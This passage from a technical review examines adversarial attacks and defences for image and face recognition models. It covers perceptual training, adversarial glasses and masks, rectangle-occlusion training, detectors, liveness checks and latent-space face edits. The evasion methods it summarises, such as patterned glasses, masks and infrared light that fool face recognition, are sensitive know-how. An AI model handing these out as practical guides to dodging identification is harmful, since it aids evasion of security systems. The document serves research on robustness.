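ℓ∞ training helped against all eight attacks, most clearly against wood grain, snow and shifted colours. It did almost nothing against coloured polygons and Gabor noise, both of which lay strong patterns over the image. It also lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 54.5%, a high price for an average accuracy of 10% under attack.

Larger networks gained more. An ordinary ConvNeXt network with 89 million parameters averaged 9.7% accuracy against the unfamiliar attacks, while an ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt-base of the same size averaged 22.3% and kept 76.1% clean accuracy. Some networks got similar results without adversarial training. DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images, averaged 27.7%, with 46.2% accuracy against the coloured polygons. A large ConvNeXt-V2 network averaged 19.2%, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4 levels.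 A network can therefore resist many unfamiliar attacks without resisting small pixel changes, so the two kinds of robustness are at least partly separate.

Kaufmann and colleagues also combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which augments training images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, this raised average accuracy under unfamiliar attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under those attacks, so most of the robustness still depended on adversarial training.

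### Replacing the pixel norm with a learned distance

If robustness carries over poorly because S is too narrow, engineers could choose a wider S. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to include every change a person would not notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of a neural network. LPIPS normalizes the activations in each layer for an image x and joins them into one vector φ(x). The distance between two images is ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

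Perceptual adversarial training solves the usual min-max problem with this distance in place of a pixel norm:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x′ is the altered image and d is the LPIPS distance. The inner problem is harder than before, because clipping pixel values does not return an image to the set of those within a given LPIPS distance. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks approximates both the best step and the projection numerically. Their stronger attack replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximizes

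loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows linearly outside it. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, an altered image at distance 0.6 has a penalty of 1, so the attack would still accept the image if it raised the loss by 2. With λ = 30, the penalty would be 3 and the attack would reject it. The full attack therefore searches for a suitable λ, then projects the final image into the budget. Training uses a faster version that skips both steps. This version sometimes produces images slightly outside the budget, which would invalidate a test but does little harm in training. Training with it takes only slightly longer than ordinary PGD training.

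Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well LPIPS distance matches human judgement by showing people pairs of original and altered images for one second each. Across seven kinds of attack, the share of pairs that people called different had a correlation of 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed using AlexNet. Kinds of change that were about equally noticeable had similar LPIPS distances but widely varying pixel norms, so one LPIPS budget can cover many kinds that would require very different pixel budgets.

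They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 and tested them against five attacks that the perceptual method had not used in training. Union accuracy here is the share of images a network classifies correctly under all five attacks.

| Test | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| ℓ2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
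| JPEG frequencies | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Spatial warping | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Union of all five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training had more than twice the union accuracy of ℓ2 training, mainly because it resisted warping better. Compared with ℓ∞ training, its accuracy was nine points lower on clean images and nearly eleven points lower under ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, a version that computed the distance with AlexNet reached a union accuracy of 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for training on the most damaging of four attacks, and took a quarter of the training time. But its clean accuracy was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

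The wider set S more plausibly contains T, but the model resists S much less well. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack reduced the ImageNet-100 network in the table to 2.4% accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues also measured a smaller benefit from perceptual training, which averaged 26.2% on a 100-class version of their benchmark, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained with a pixel norm. The wider set still excludes visible stickers, because people notice them even when they can still tell what the picture shows.

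### Multi-attack results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have each improved union accuracy by a few points. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) chooses among several expert subnetworks for each image. Its union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100 it was 39.65%, up from 37.52%, with a clean accuracy of 73.58%.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because attack budgets and definitions vary. *S2O* (2026), which regularizes the statistics of a network's weights, claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets, one with an ℓ∞ limit of 2 levels and the other with a limit of 8. Little can be inferred about one set from a result on the other. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. A network with 50% accuracy on one attack and 30% on the other would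 score 40% by that definition, but its true union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks, could not exceed 30%.

*Auto-ART* found that, across ten RobustBench models, accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. In the four models for which it reports results for each norm, ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging, as they were for Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network.

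*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) offers some of the best recent evidence that training against norm-bounded attacks carries over to semantic ones. It fine-tunes an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three epochs against one attack at a time and measures the effect on robustness to 21 attacks. Fine-tuning against norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the attacks that the paper classes as semantic, while fine-tuning against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones. Because the fine-tuning was short and the starting network was already robust, the experiment measures what extra training adds rather than the whole effect of ℓ∞ training.

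*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from all these lines of work as limited. According to the paper, new training objectives are only marginally better than plain adversarial training, and larger networks and ensembles require too many resources for practical use.

### Average attacks and chosen attacks

Supporters of bounded training can point to improvements against changes that look nothing like pixel noise. ℓ∞ training made a ResNet-50 more robust to warping, snow and wood grain, and more than doubled the average for a ConvNeXt. Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation, which is that a network that stops using fragile features should resist every attack that exploits them. An engineer who doesn't know what the next attack will be still has to train against something, and small pixel changes are easy to generate and precisely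 defined.

However, the MNIST thresholds show that robustness can come from a trick tailored to one perturbation set, and Kang and colleagues' networks lost general robustness as their ℓ∞ budgets grew. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on some tasks, robustness to one kind of change conflicts with robustness to another, whatever the training method. A model's robustness outside its perturbation set therefore can't be assumed without testing.

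Much of the disagreement depends on whether the attacker can choose the attack. ℓ∞ training raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy over eight attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%, but its accuracy under the most damaging of them rose only from 0.0% to 0.7%. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) found the same pattern across nine types of attack, each at twenty strengths. Defences had improved average robustness, but sixteen models still did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

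The average is a reasonable guide when nobody selects the changes for their effect. Security depends on the worst case, because an attacker who finds that snow fails can try polygons. But he can use only the changes available to him, and a traveller at a border gate cannot alter JPEG frequencies. For a face model, the relevant worst case is the most damaging object he could wear or change he could make to his face, which cannot be measured using photographs of dogs and trucks.

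## Glasses, stickers and masks

A person cannot wear the faint noise that PGD training guards against, because printing introduces errors larger than the noise. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face classifier in every attempt by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels. But when they printed a pattern and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 levels per pixel, more than thirteen times the change the attack required. Even a perturbation budget of 8 levels is well below that error. They therefore moved the attack to the frames of a pair of glasses, where strong colours survive printing and look less out of place than on skin.

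### Simulated glasses and worn glasses

Sharif and colleagues attacked three closed-set classifiers whose parameters they knew. One recognised 2,622 celebrities, and they adapted it to make two smaller classifiers, which recognised 10 and 143 people, including three of the researchers. The frames covered about 6.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. When the researchers added the frames to photographs digitally, dodging succeeded in every attempt. Impersonating a randomly chosen person succeeded in 91.7% of attempts on the celebrity classifier and in every attempt on the two smaller ones.

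The three researchers then wore printed frames in front of a camera. They stood at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs, and the table shows the share in which the attack worked. The last column counts an impersonation only if the classifier's confidence that the face was the victim's exceeded a threshold that kept false acceptances at or near zero.

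| Classifier | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C needed larger frames, which covered 10% of the image, to dodge the ten-person classifier. The ordinary frames failed in every photograph. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person in its training set who wore them.

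Wearing the glasses instead of simulating them lowered the average impersonation rate from 100% to 64% on the ten-person classifier and to 72% on the larger one. With the threshold, the averages were 41% and 67%. Each wearer tried only one randomly chosen victim per classifier, so other victims could have produced very different averages. Sharif and colleagues point out that one successful photograph in six may be enough to open a door that allows unlimited attempts. But in the two cases where one photograph in six succeeded, none passed the threshold.

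The group later replaced the direct search for colours with a neural network that learned to generate patterns resembling real frames. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) tested this method in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* with three wearers and four classifiers, two of them built on OpenFace, a public embedding network. Dodging worked in 97% of video images on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method, and impersonation worked in 68%, compared with 31%.

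The impersonation figure overstates how well the attack worked, because the researchers switched to another victim when one was too difficult to impersonate, trying as many as four in one case. Only about 37% of the images also passed the classifier's confidence threshold, and in four of the twelve combinations of wearer and classifier, none did.

The new patterns were also harder to spot than those made with the 2016 method. Sharif and colleagues asked 301 people to judge whether pictures of glasses showed real designs or the output of an algorithm. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 47% of the new patterns and about a third of the 2016 ones. They saw flat drawings, so the study does not measure whether a guard would notice the glasses on a face.

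### Pose, lighting and reuse

The wearers in the 2019 study moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. On the two classifiers built on VGG, the celebrity network from 2016, turning the head ten degrees up, down or sideways roughly halved the odds that the attack succeeded. On the OpenFace classifiers, tilting the head ten degrees up or down roughly tripled those odds, so an operator can't count on a slight change of pose to make the attack fail.

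Changes in lighting weakened the attack mainly when the attacker had not planned for them. Sharif and colleagues varied the lighting from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Wearers whose patterns were designed with a model of how light changes printed colours still dodged recognition in 96% of images and impersonated their target in 61%. Without that model, one wearer's average dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, but the evidence for this drop is marginal because it comes from only four classifiers. All these tests took place in one room at a fixed distance, conditions more like those at an indoor access gate than those facing a street camera.

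An attacker can sometimes use a pattern designed for other people. In simulation, ten patterns designed on photographs of 100 people let over 90% of the remaining people dodge recognition when each could choose among the ten. Worn patterns sometimes also fooled classifiers they were not designed for. Of the video images that fooled a VGG classifier, 44% to 52% also fooled the corresponding OpenFace classifier, and 20% to 28% of those that fooled an OpenFace classifier also fooled the corresponding VGG one.

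### Small in area, large in both norms

A frame changes a small share of an image's pixels by a large amount. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a frame covering 6.5% of the image changes about 9,800 of the 150,528 values. The table compares noise at the usual training budget with a frame that changes the values beneath it by 128 levels, half the brightness range.

| Change | Values changed | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
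|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8 levels everywhere | 150,528 | 8 | about 3,100 |
| Frame, 128 levels | about 9,800 | 128 | about 12,700 |

The frame's ℓ∞ norm is sixteen times the budget. Its ℓ2 norm is about four times that of the largest change the budget allows, so an ℓ2 limit of similar size would also exclude the frame. An ℓ2 limit of 12,700 would include it, but would also allow every value in the photograph to change by 33 levels, so training would have to cover many changes that nobody could wear.

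In the 2019 simulations, attacks succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed. When a pattern could differ from a plain frame by at most 12% of the brightness range, or about 31 levels, dodging succeeded in 37% to 85% of attempts, depending on the classifier, and impersonation in 3% to 13%. At a limit of 47%, or about 120 levels, dodging always succeeded and impersonation succeeded in 78% to 100% of attempts. Attacks at the larger limit also ran for 300 steps instead of 100, which may explain part of the difference. Even the smaller limit was nearly four times the limit normally used in adversarial training.

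### PGD training against the glasses

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether PGD training helps against the glasses. They adapted a VGG face network to recognise ten celebrities. Without a defence, it classified 98.94% of 470 test photographs correctly. The attacker knew the network's parameters and optimised the colours inside the 2016 frames to make it give any wrong name. The frames were simulated, so the attack didn't have to work after printing, under different lighting or when the head turned.

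The most robust models, trained with PGD at ε = 8, correctly classified fewer than 70% of the unaltered photographs and fewer than 40% under strong eyeglass attacks. At ε = 16, ordinary PGD training made no progress. Wu and colleagues also tried curriculum training, which starts at ε = 4 and doubles ε each time the model adapts. This preserved much more accuracy on unaltered photographs but gave far less protection against the glasses, even when the final ε was 32.

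The models might have failed to learn robustness to pixel noise, or they might have learned it without becoming much more robust to glasses. To find out which explanation was right, Wu and colleagues attacked the curriculum-trained models with the kind of noise used in their training.

| Final training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98.9% | 0.0% |
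| 4 | 97.5% | 46.6% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 69.4% |
| 16 | 90.6% | 73.6% |
| 32 | 80.9% | 63.8% |

These models had clearly learned to resist noise, so the mismatch between noise and glasses explains their poor results. This explanation is less certain for the models that did best against the glasses, because the control covers only curriculum training. A model that misidentifies more than 30% of unaltered photographs when choosing among ten people has also had trouble learning the task itself.

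Randomized smoothing did even worse. It adds random noise to many copies of a photograph (1,000 in these tests), classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Under the glasses attack, its accuracy was below 20% even when the attack was fairly weak, and often close to zero when it was strong. Yet the best smoothed model kept 83% accuracy under the largest ℓ2 noise attack tested, which left the undefended network with 3%. Smoothing did better than PGD training against another local attack, adversarial stickers on traffic signs, keeping 62.5% accuracy compared with 42.5%.

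### Training on rectangles instead

Wu and colleagues' remedy keeps the min-max problem but changes the perturbation set. Glasses and stickers differ in shape, but both cover a limited part of the image with a pattern the attacker chooses. The new set therefore contains every image in which one fixed-size rectangle, placed anywhere, holds an adversarial pattern. The researchers call training on these images Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA).

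The inner problem now has two parts, where to put the rectangle and what to put in it. Solving them together would be slow. If the corner of a rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels moves in steps of five pixels, it fits into the image in about 900 positions, and running 50 PGD steps in each would take over 40,000 gradient computations per photograph. DOA separates the two parts:

1. Place a plain grey rectangle in each position and keep the position that raises the loss most.
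2. Run PGD on the pixels inside that rectangle, with a budget of about 128 levels, while leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged.
3. Train the network to give the correct name for the result.

A faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and tries the grey rectangle only there. Either version can miss the worst rectangle, because the best place for a grey rectangle may not be the best place for a coloured pattern.

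In Wu and colleagues' tests, DOA made the network much more robust to the glasses than PGD training or smoothing did, and changing the shape of the rectangle made little difference as long as its area stayed about the same. Tong and colleagues, whose team shares two members with Wu's, put the improvement in robustness at 80% for this network. DOA trains on rectangles and glasses frames aren't rectangular, so it evidently taught the network something more general about local patterns.

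The results for square patches are more detailed. In this attack, a single patch, placed at random positions and angles, has to make photographs of different people look like one chosen victim. The table gives accuracy for patches that cover different shares of the image.

| Patch size | Undefended | PGD curriculum, up to ε = 16 | Smoothing | DOA, 100 × 50 | DOA, 70 × 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
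| No patch | 99.3% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

PGD training lowered accuracy against the smallest patches, which covered 5% of the image. Wu and colleagues tried eight versions with different budgets and training schedules, and these had 22% to 57% accuracy, compared with 81% for the undefended network. A defence designed for one kind of change can therefore increase the damage from another, even when both attacks are computed from the same gradients.

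DOA did not reduce clean accuracy here. Although its training rectangles covered only about 10% of the image, it remained effective against patches of up to 15%, then weakened quickly as patches grew larger. Larger rectangles in training might extend its range, but they would also hide more of the face. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rectangles already cover the eyes or upper lip and make the face harder for a person to recognise. If the pattern hides too much, the altered photograph no longer counts as an adversarial example, and the network is trained to give an answer that the picture may not contain.

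### A mask defeats most of the retrained models

In FaceSec, Tong and colleagues later tested DOA on more networks and objects. They built closed-set classifiers for 100 people from five public face models, retrained each with DOA, and attacked them with simulated glasses, stickers and face masks. Each mask carried a coarse grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells, because cloth cannot hold as fine a pattern as glossy paper.

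The VGGFace classifier, whose architecture Wu and colleagues had also used, kept more than 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. Mask attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained classifiers. On the fifth, FaceNet, their success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but DOA protected it much less well against glasses and stickers. An attacker who knew which model was in use could therefore choose the type of object most likely to fool it.

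The mask's size probably explains part of its success, since it covers much more of the face than DOA's training rectangles, and DOA also failed against large patches. Size alone cannot explain FaceNet's opposite result. The networks may have learned to handle covered faces differently, but the experiment does not show how. Each person contributed only one test photograph, so one photograph changes a success rate by a full percentage point, but the gaps between the objects are probably too large to be due to chance.

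In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) similarly describe adversarial training in general as safe against specific attacks but vulnerable to others.

Masks are also unusually easy to reuse. Tong and colleagues designed one pattern for each group of 20 photographs and measured how often it made the ordinary classifiers give a wrong name.

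| Classifier | Pixel noise, ε = 8 | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 15% | 23% | 9% | 56% |
| FaceNet | 21% | 62% | 61% | 91% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 8% | 8% | 0% | 67% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 5% | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 2% | 0% | 67% |

Every attack in the table succeeded at least 91% of the time when each photograph had its own pattern. When 20 photographs shared one pattern, noise, glasses and stickers rarely succeeded against the ArcFace models, but masks still succeeded in about two thirds of cases. A shared pattern matters in practice because somebody could manufacture it once for many wearers.

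### Worn objects against embeddings

A border gate uses an open-set model, and attacks with worn objects appear to transfer more easily to such models than to closed-set ones. Another part of FaceSec tested a black-box attacker who designed the pattern on a group of substitute models. The table gives the success rates for dodging, again in simulation and against models without adversarial training.

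| Target | Type | Pixel noise, ε = 8 | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Closed-set | 40% | 23% | 5% | 26% |
| | Open-set | 26% | 79% | 56% | 67% |
| FaceNet | Closed-set | 83% | 13% | 1% | 30% |
| | Open-set | 55% | 54% | 13% | 62% |

Tong and colleagues conclude from these results that open-set systems are more vulnerable. The difference is large on both models for worn objects, but pixel noise succeeds less often on the open-set versions. A ranking of attacks based on closed-set classifiers could therefore be wrong for a gate.

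However, dodging is easier in the open-set test. A closed-set attack succeeds only if one of the 99 other people becomes the most likely answer. In the open-set test, the attacker only had to push the similarity between two photographs below a threshold set at one false match in 1,000. Covering part of the face may cause much of that drop in similarity, even without the pattern.

In the earlier example, two embeddings of the same person were 53° apart and the threshold was 74°, which left a margin of 21°. If a plain mask moved the wearer's embedding 12° further from that of his enrolled photograph, an adversarial pattern would have only 9° left to overcome. A closed-set classifier could still name the wearer correctly after the same shift if nobody else on its list became a better match. Comparing patterned masks with plain ones would separate the effect of the pattern from that of the mask.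 Adversarial training is not meant to fix a gate that rejects too many people in plain masks.

None of these experiments tests worn objects against a PGD-trained embedding model, which is the test needed to tell whether PGD training would protect a border gate against them. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers for ten people, and Tong and colleagues' DOA models are classifiers for 100. The open-set models attacked in FaceSec had ordinary training. Yang and colleagues tested PGD-trained embedding models in RobFR, but against small pixel changes.

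The available evidence suggests that PGD training would do little to protect such a model from glasses or masks. It helped only modestly in the closed-set tests with glasses and made small patches more damaging. An embedding model could still behave differently, as the transfer rates show. Anyone who runs the missing experiment would also have to count only the pairs that the model accepts before the attack. The adversarially trained embedding models that Kim and colleagues tested rejected about half or more of all genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000. Counting those rejections as successful dodging would make glasses appear to work even when they had no effect.

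### Fabric, depth and light

Later attacks use other materials and depend less on access to the target's parameters. *Adversarial Mask*, reviewed in the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), puts a universal pattern on a fabric mask, and *SASMask* searches for realistic mask designs that impersonate a chosen person. The same survey describes an attack that combines a local patch with faint noise over the whole face, which raised success rates in both white-box and black-box tests. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) develops physical patches for black-box dodging attacks, and *SAP-DIFF* (2025) uses diffusion models to generate patches against black-box face models.

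Some attacks also use three-dimensional shapes. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes AT3D, a 2023 method that produces textured shapes for the wearer's face. It reports that these shapes transfer better to models the attacker cannot inspect and can evade anti-spoofing defences as well as recognition. A flat rectangle in a training photograph imitates such a shape poorly, because the shape looks different from different angles and can alter the apparent form of a cheek or nose. Whether DOA would help against AT3D is an open question.

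A projector can replace the printed object. *Adversarial Camouflage* also describes ProjAttacker, which projects the image of an adversarial 3D mask onto the face. Wang and colleagues treat infrared light as another medium for attacks. Light mixes with the skin's colours instead of covering them, and it spreads over a larger area than a sticker, so neither noise of 8 levels nor an opaque rectangle represents it well.

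Near-infrared light can also prevent the system from detecting a face. In their 2016 study, Sharif and colleagues describe glasses by Yamada and colleagues that emit this light, to which camera sensors respond. It adds so much noise to the image that the detector may not find a face. Sharif and colleagues judge this effective but conspicuous. They also simulated attacks on a popular detector by altering photographs of people already wearing accessories such as a wig or a winter hat, and hid all 20 faces from it. If the detector finds no face, the recognition model receives no input, so even a perfectly robust embedding cannot help.

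*Adversarial Camouflage* notes that many of these newer attacks still require special equipment or fabrication, or a separate design for each person. This effort matters less to an attacker with one valuable target than to someone hoping to avoid cameras every day.

### Detectors and liveness checks

An operator could leave the recognition model unchanged and try to detect the attack instead. Wu and colleagues consider detection weaker than robustness, because even a perfect detector doesn't provide the correct answer. This matters less at a staffed border gate, which can reject a suspicious photograph and send the traveller to an officer. But a surveillance system that flags a pair of glasses still can't identify the wearer.

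Detectors also have to work against an attacker who knows about them. In their 2019 study, Sharif and colleagues trained a second network to recognise adversarial photographs from the internal activations of the VGG face network. It made no errors on 20 people who were not in its training data. They then designed glasses to fool both networks at once. In simulation, dodging always succeeded, and impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on the ten-person classifier and 90% on the larger one. The patterns designed to evade the detector looked slightly less realistic. People judged 43% of them to be real, compared with 49% of those designed without the detector.

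Liveness checks test whether a living person is in front of the camera and are meant to stop somebody who holds up a photograph or plays a video. Sharif and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that such checks can largely stop attacks with 3D-printed masks or downloaded photographs. Kilany and Mahfouz class adversarial glasses as spoof attacks, along with 3D masks and replayed videos. But a person in patterned glasses is alive and present, with a moving face of normal depth, so a check for those properties should let him through. Some anti-spoofing systems may detect printed paper by its texture, but AT3D's reported success suggests that an attacker can design attacks that get past such systems too.

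Few researchers have tested worn attacks on complete systems. Wang and colleagues cite 26 works in which researchers photographed people or objects under laboratory conditions and then passed the pictures to a model or a commercial service. They cite only four that tested working products in uncontrolled settings, such as phones that unlock by face recognition and the payment app Alipay. Laboratory photographs show that a pattern survives printing and a camera lens, but not that it also survives a product's cropping, liveness check and limit on attempts.

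The simplest defence at a gate is to ask travellers to take off their glasses and masks before the photograph. Because this removes the object itself, it works as well against future patterns as against the one from 2016, and the model doesn't have to change. It doesn't help with street cameras, because nobody asks passers-by to uncover their faces.

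## Free edits of the face: age, pose, expression and generated images

Even without glasses or a mask, a face's appearance changes with age, expression, pose and make-up. Someone who uploads a photograph, for example to open a bank account online, can edit all of these digitally or generate a new face. Such changes usually exceed any small pixel budget and spread well beyond one rectangle, so researchers had to define the attack differently.

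### An attack without a pixel limit

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, base their definition on human judgement. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for an image x, and o(x) the answer people give. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image for which

o(x) ≠ f(x)

Unrestricted adversarial examples need not resemble an existing photograph, though they include ordinary adversarial examples with small pixel changes. When there is no labelled original close to an image, a person has to look at the image to establish what it shows. Song and colleagues gave each image to five paid workers, who could also answer that it belonged to no class, and took the majority vote.

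Song and colleagues tested this attack on two MNIST networks with certified robustness. A proof guaranteed that the stronger network would classify 94.2% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They generated new digits that this network misclassified, and people recognised 88.8% of them as the intended digit. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only small changes to existing images. However, people recognised only 57.3% of the generated 1s, so the human check ruled out many apparent successes.

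In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with a stricter rule. Each image shows a bird or a bicycle, and an attack counts only if all the judges agree on the label and the model confidently gives the other one. The model may decline to answer, but it must correctly classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart in any picture.

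In face verification, people have to judge whether two photographs show the same person. A dodging attack succeeds if people see the same person in both photographs but the system fails to match them. An impersonation attack succeeds if people see two different people but the system matches the photographs.

### When people cannot agree who it is

Adding a smile to a photograph rarely creates doubt about who it shows, but heavy ageing can. Suppose somebody edits a photograph of a 30-year-old man to make him look 80. If he had really aged, official records could establish his identity even if nobody recognised him. The edited picture shows a face he has never had, so only human opinion can decide whether it is still his. Song and colleagues' rule would follow the majority of judges, while Brown and colleagues' rule would discard the picture if even one judge disagreed.

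A person in heavy make-up is still the same person, but strangers may not recognise her. Under a definition that relies on human judgement, her photograph is then not an adversarial example, even though a watch-list camera has missed the person it was meant to find. The definition is reasonable for evaluating a model, because a model cannot recover an identity that the picture no longer shows, but it excludes some disguises that an operator would worry about.

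A blend of two faces may have no single correct identity. If the embeddings of two people are 90° apart and the blend's embedding lies halfway between them, it is 45° from each. A face recognition system with the 74° threshold from the earlier examples would accept the blend as either person. Judges might also see both people in it, and Brown and colleagues would then exclude it as ambiguous. But if such a picture got into a passport, both people could use it at a border gate.

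People also make mistakes with unedited photographs. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and about 85% of their answers for unedited pairs were correct. The study's seven ordinary face models accepted at least 97% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%. If all pairs were equally hard and judges decided independently, a majority of five judges would be right about 97% of the time, but all five would be right only 44% of the time. The voting rule therefore strongly affects which attacks count.

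### A budget inside a generator

An attack may try dozens of edits on each photograph, and nobody can ask a panel about every one. Researchers instead limit the edit inside a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a face. Nearby codes usually produce similar faces, and some directions in the space of codes correspond to features such as age or pose. To edit a photograph x, the attacker first finds a code l whose picture G(l) closely matches it, then adds a change δ to the code. The perturbation set becomes

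S = { G(l + δ) : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β }

where β replaces the pixel budget ε. PGD works as it does with an ℓ2 budget, except that it follows the gradient back through the face model and the generator to the code. The pixels may change a great deal, since even a slight turn of the head moves every edge in the picture.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, allowed changes in only five directions and gave each its own limit: 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.8 for smile, and 0.2 for gender. They combined the limits into one condition:

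(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

An edit that moves the code by 0.3 towards greater age uses (0.3/0.5)² = 0.36 of this allowance. That leaves 0.64, which is enough to change the smile by up to 0.64, because (0.64/0.8)² = 0.64. An attacker therefore can't push every feature to its limit at once.

Neither kind of budget guarantees that the person stays the same. Moving the generator's input code by the same distance can change one face more recognisably than another. Pérez and colleagues chose their limits by inspecting many generated pictures. They also acknowledge that the directions are partly entangled, so changing one feature may change another.

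Song and colleagues used a second classifier to keep each generated image in its intended class, but *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can pass this check without looking realistic to people. For faces, the second classifier would be another face recognition model, which the same edit might fool.

The set is also narrower than the word "unrestricted" suggests, because it contains only faces that one generator can produce from codes close to one starting code. Resistance to these edits is evidence of robustness only for that generator and budget, so other edits may still succeed.

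### How ordinary models respond

Pérez and colleagues attacked 5,000 generated faces that models had to identify among 100,000 generated people. With ten PGD steps and ten restarts, ArcFace kept 84.9% accuracy, and two versions of FaceNet kept 76.9% and 71.0%. None of the three models had undergone adversarial training.

On all three models, the attack used the largest share of its allowed change on eyeglasses and the smallest shares on smile and gender. Accuracy under attack fell from around 85% with 5,000 enrolled people to around 70% with a million. Enrolling more people also lowers accuracy in ordinary searches.

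These accuracies depend heavily on how well the attack searches. FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, fooled ArcFace on all 5,000 faces, but only three of its edits were within the budget, compared with about 750 for PGD. Pérez and colleagues also applied randomized smoothing to the latent codes and could certify very few answers across the permitted range. They conclude that stronger attacks would fool the models, which may be true, but a missing certificate does not prove that a successful attack exists.

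### Training on edited faces

Shapira and colleagues designed BoundStyle, a dodging attack fast enough to use in training. It edits a photograph's latent code so that the resulting image's embedding is less similar to the enrolled photograph's. They adjust the generator, StyleGAN3, so that the unedited code closely reproduces the original. BoundStyle mainly made faces look older or younger, changed the lighting and nose shape, turned the head, and slightly altered the face width. The attack took 8.3 seconds per photograph, compared with 79 seconds for DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that edits faces through a diffusion model.

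Their defence, STYLEAT, fine-tunes an existing face model with a loss in three parts:

L = λ₁ · L_clean + λ₂ · L_semantic + λ₃ · L_pixel

Each part is a triplet loss. The first uses unaltered photographs, and the second uses photographs edited by a three-step version of BoundStyle at β = 3. The third adds two PGD steps with a pixel budget of 24 levels to the edited photographs, so the model also trains on both kinds of change together. For a ResNet, the weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Preparing the latent codes took about nine days on one graphics card, and training then took up to four days on eight.

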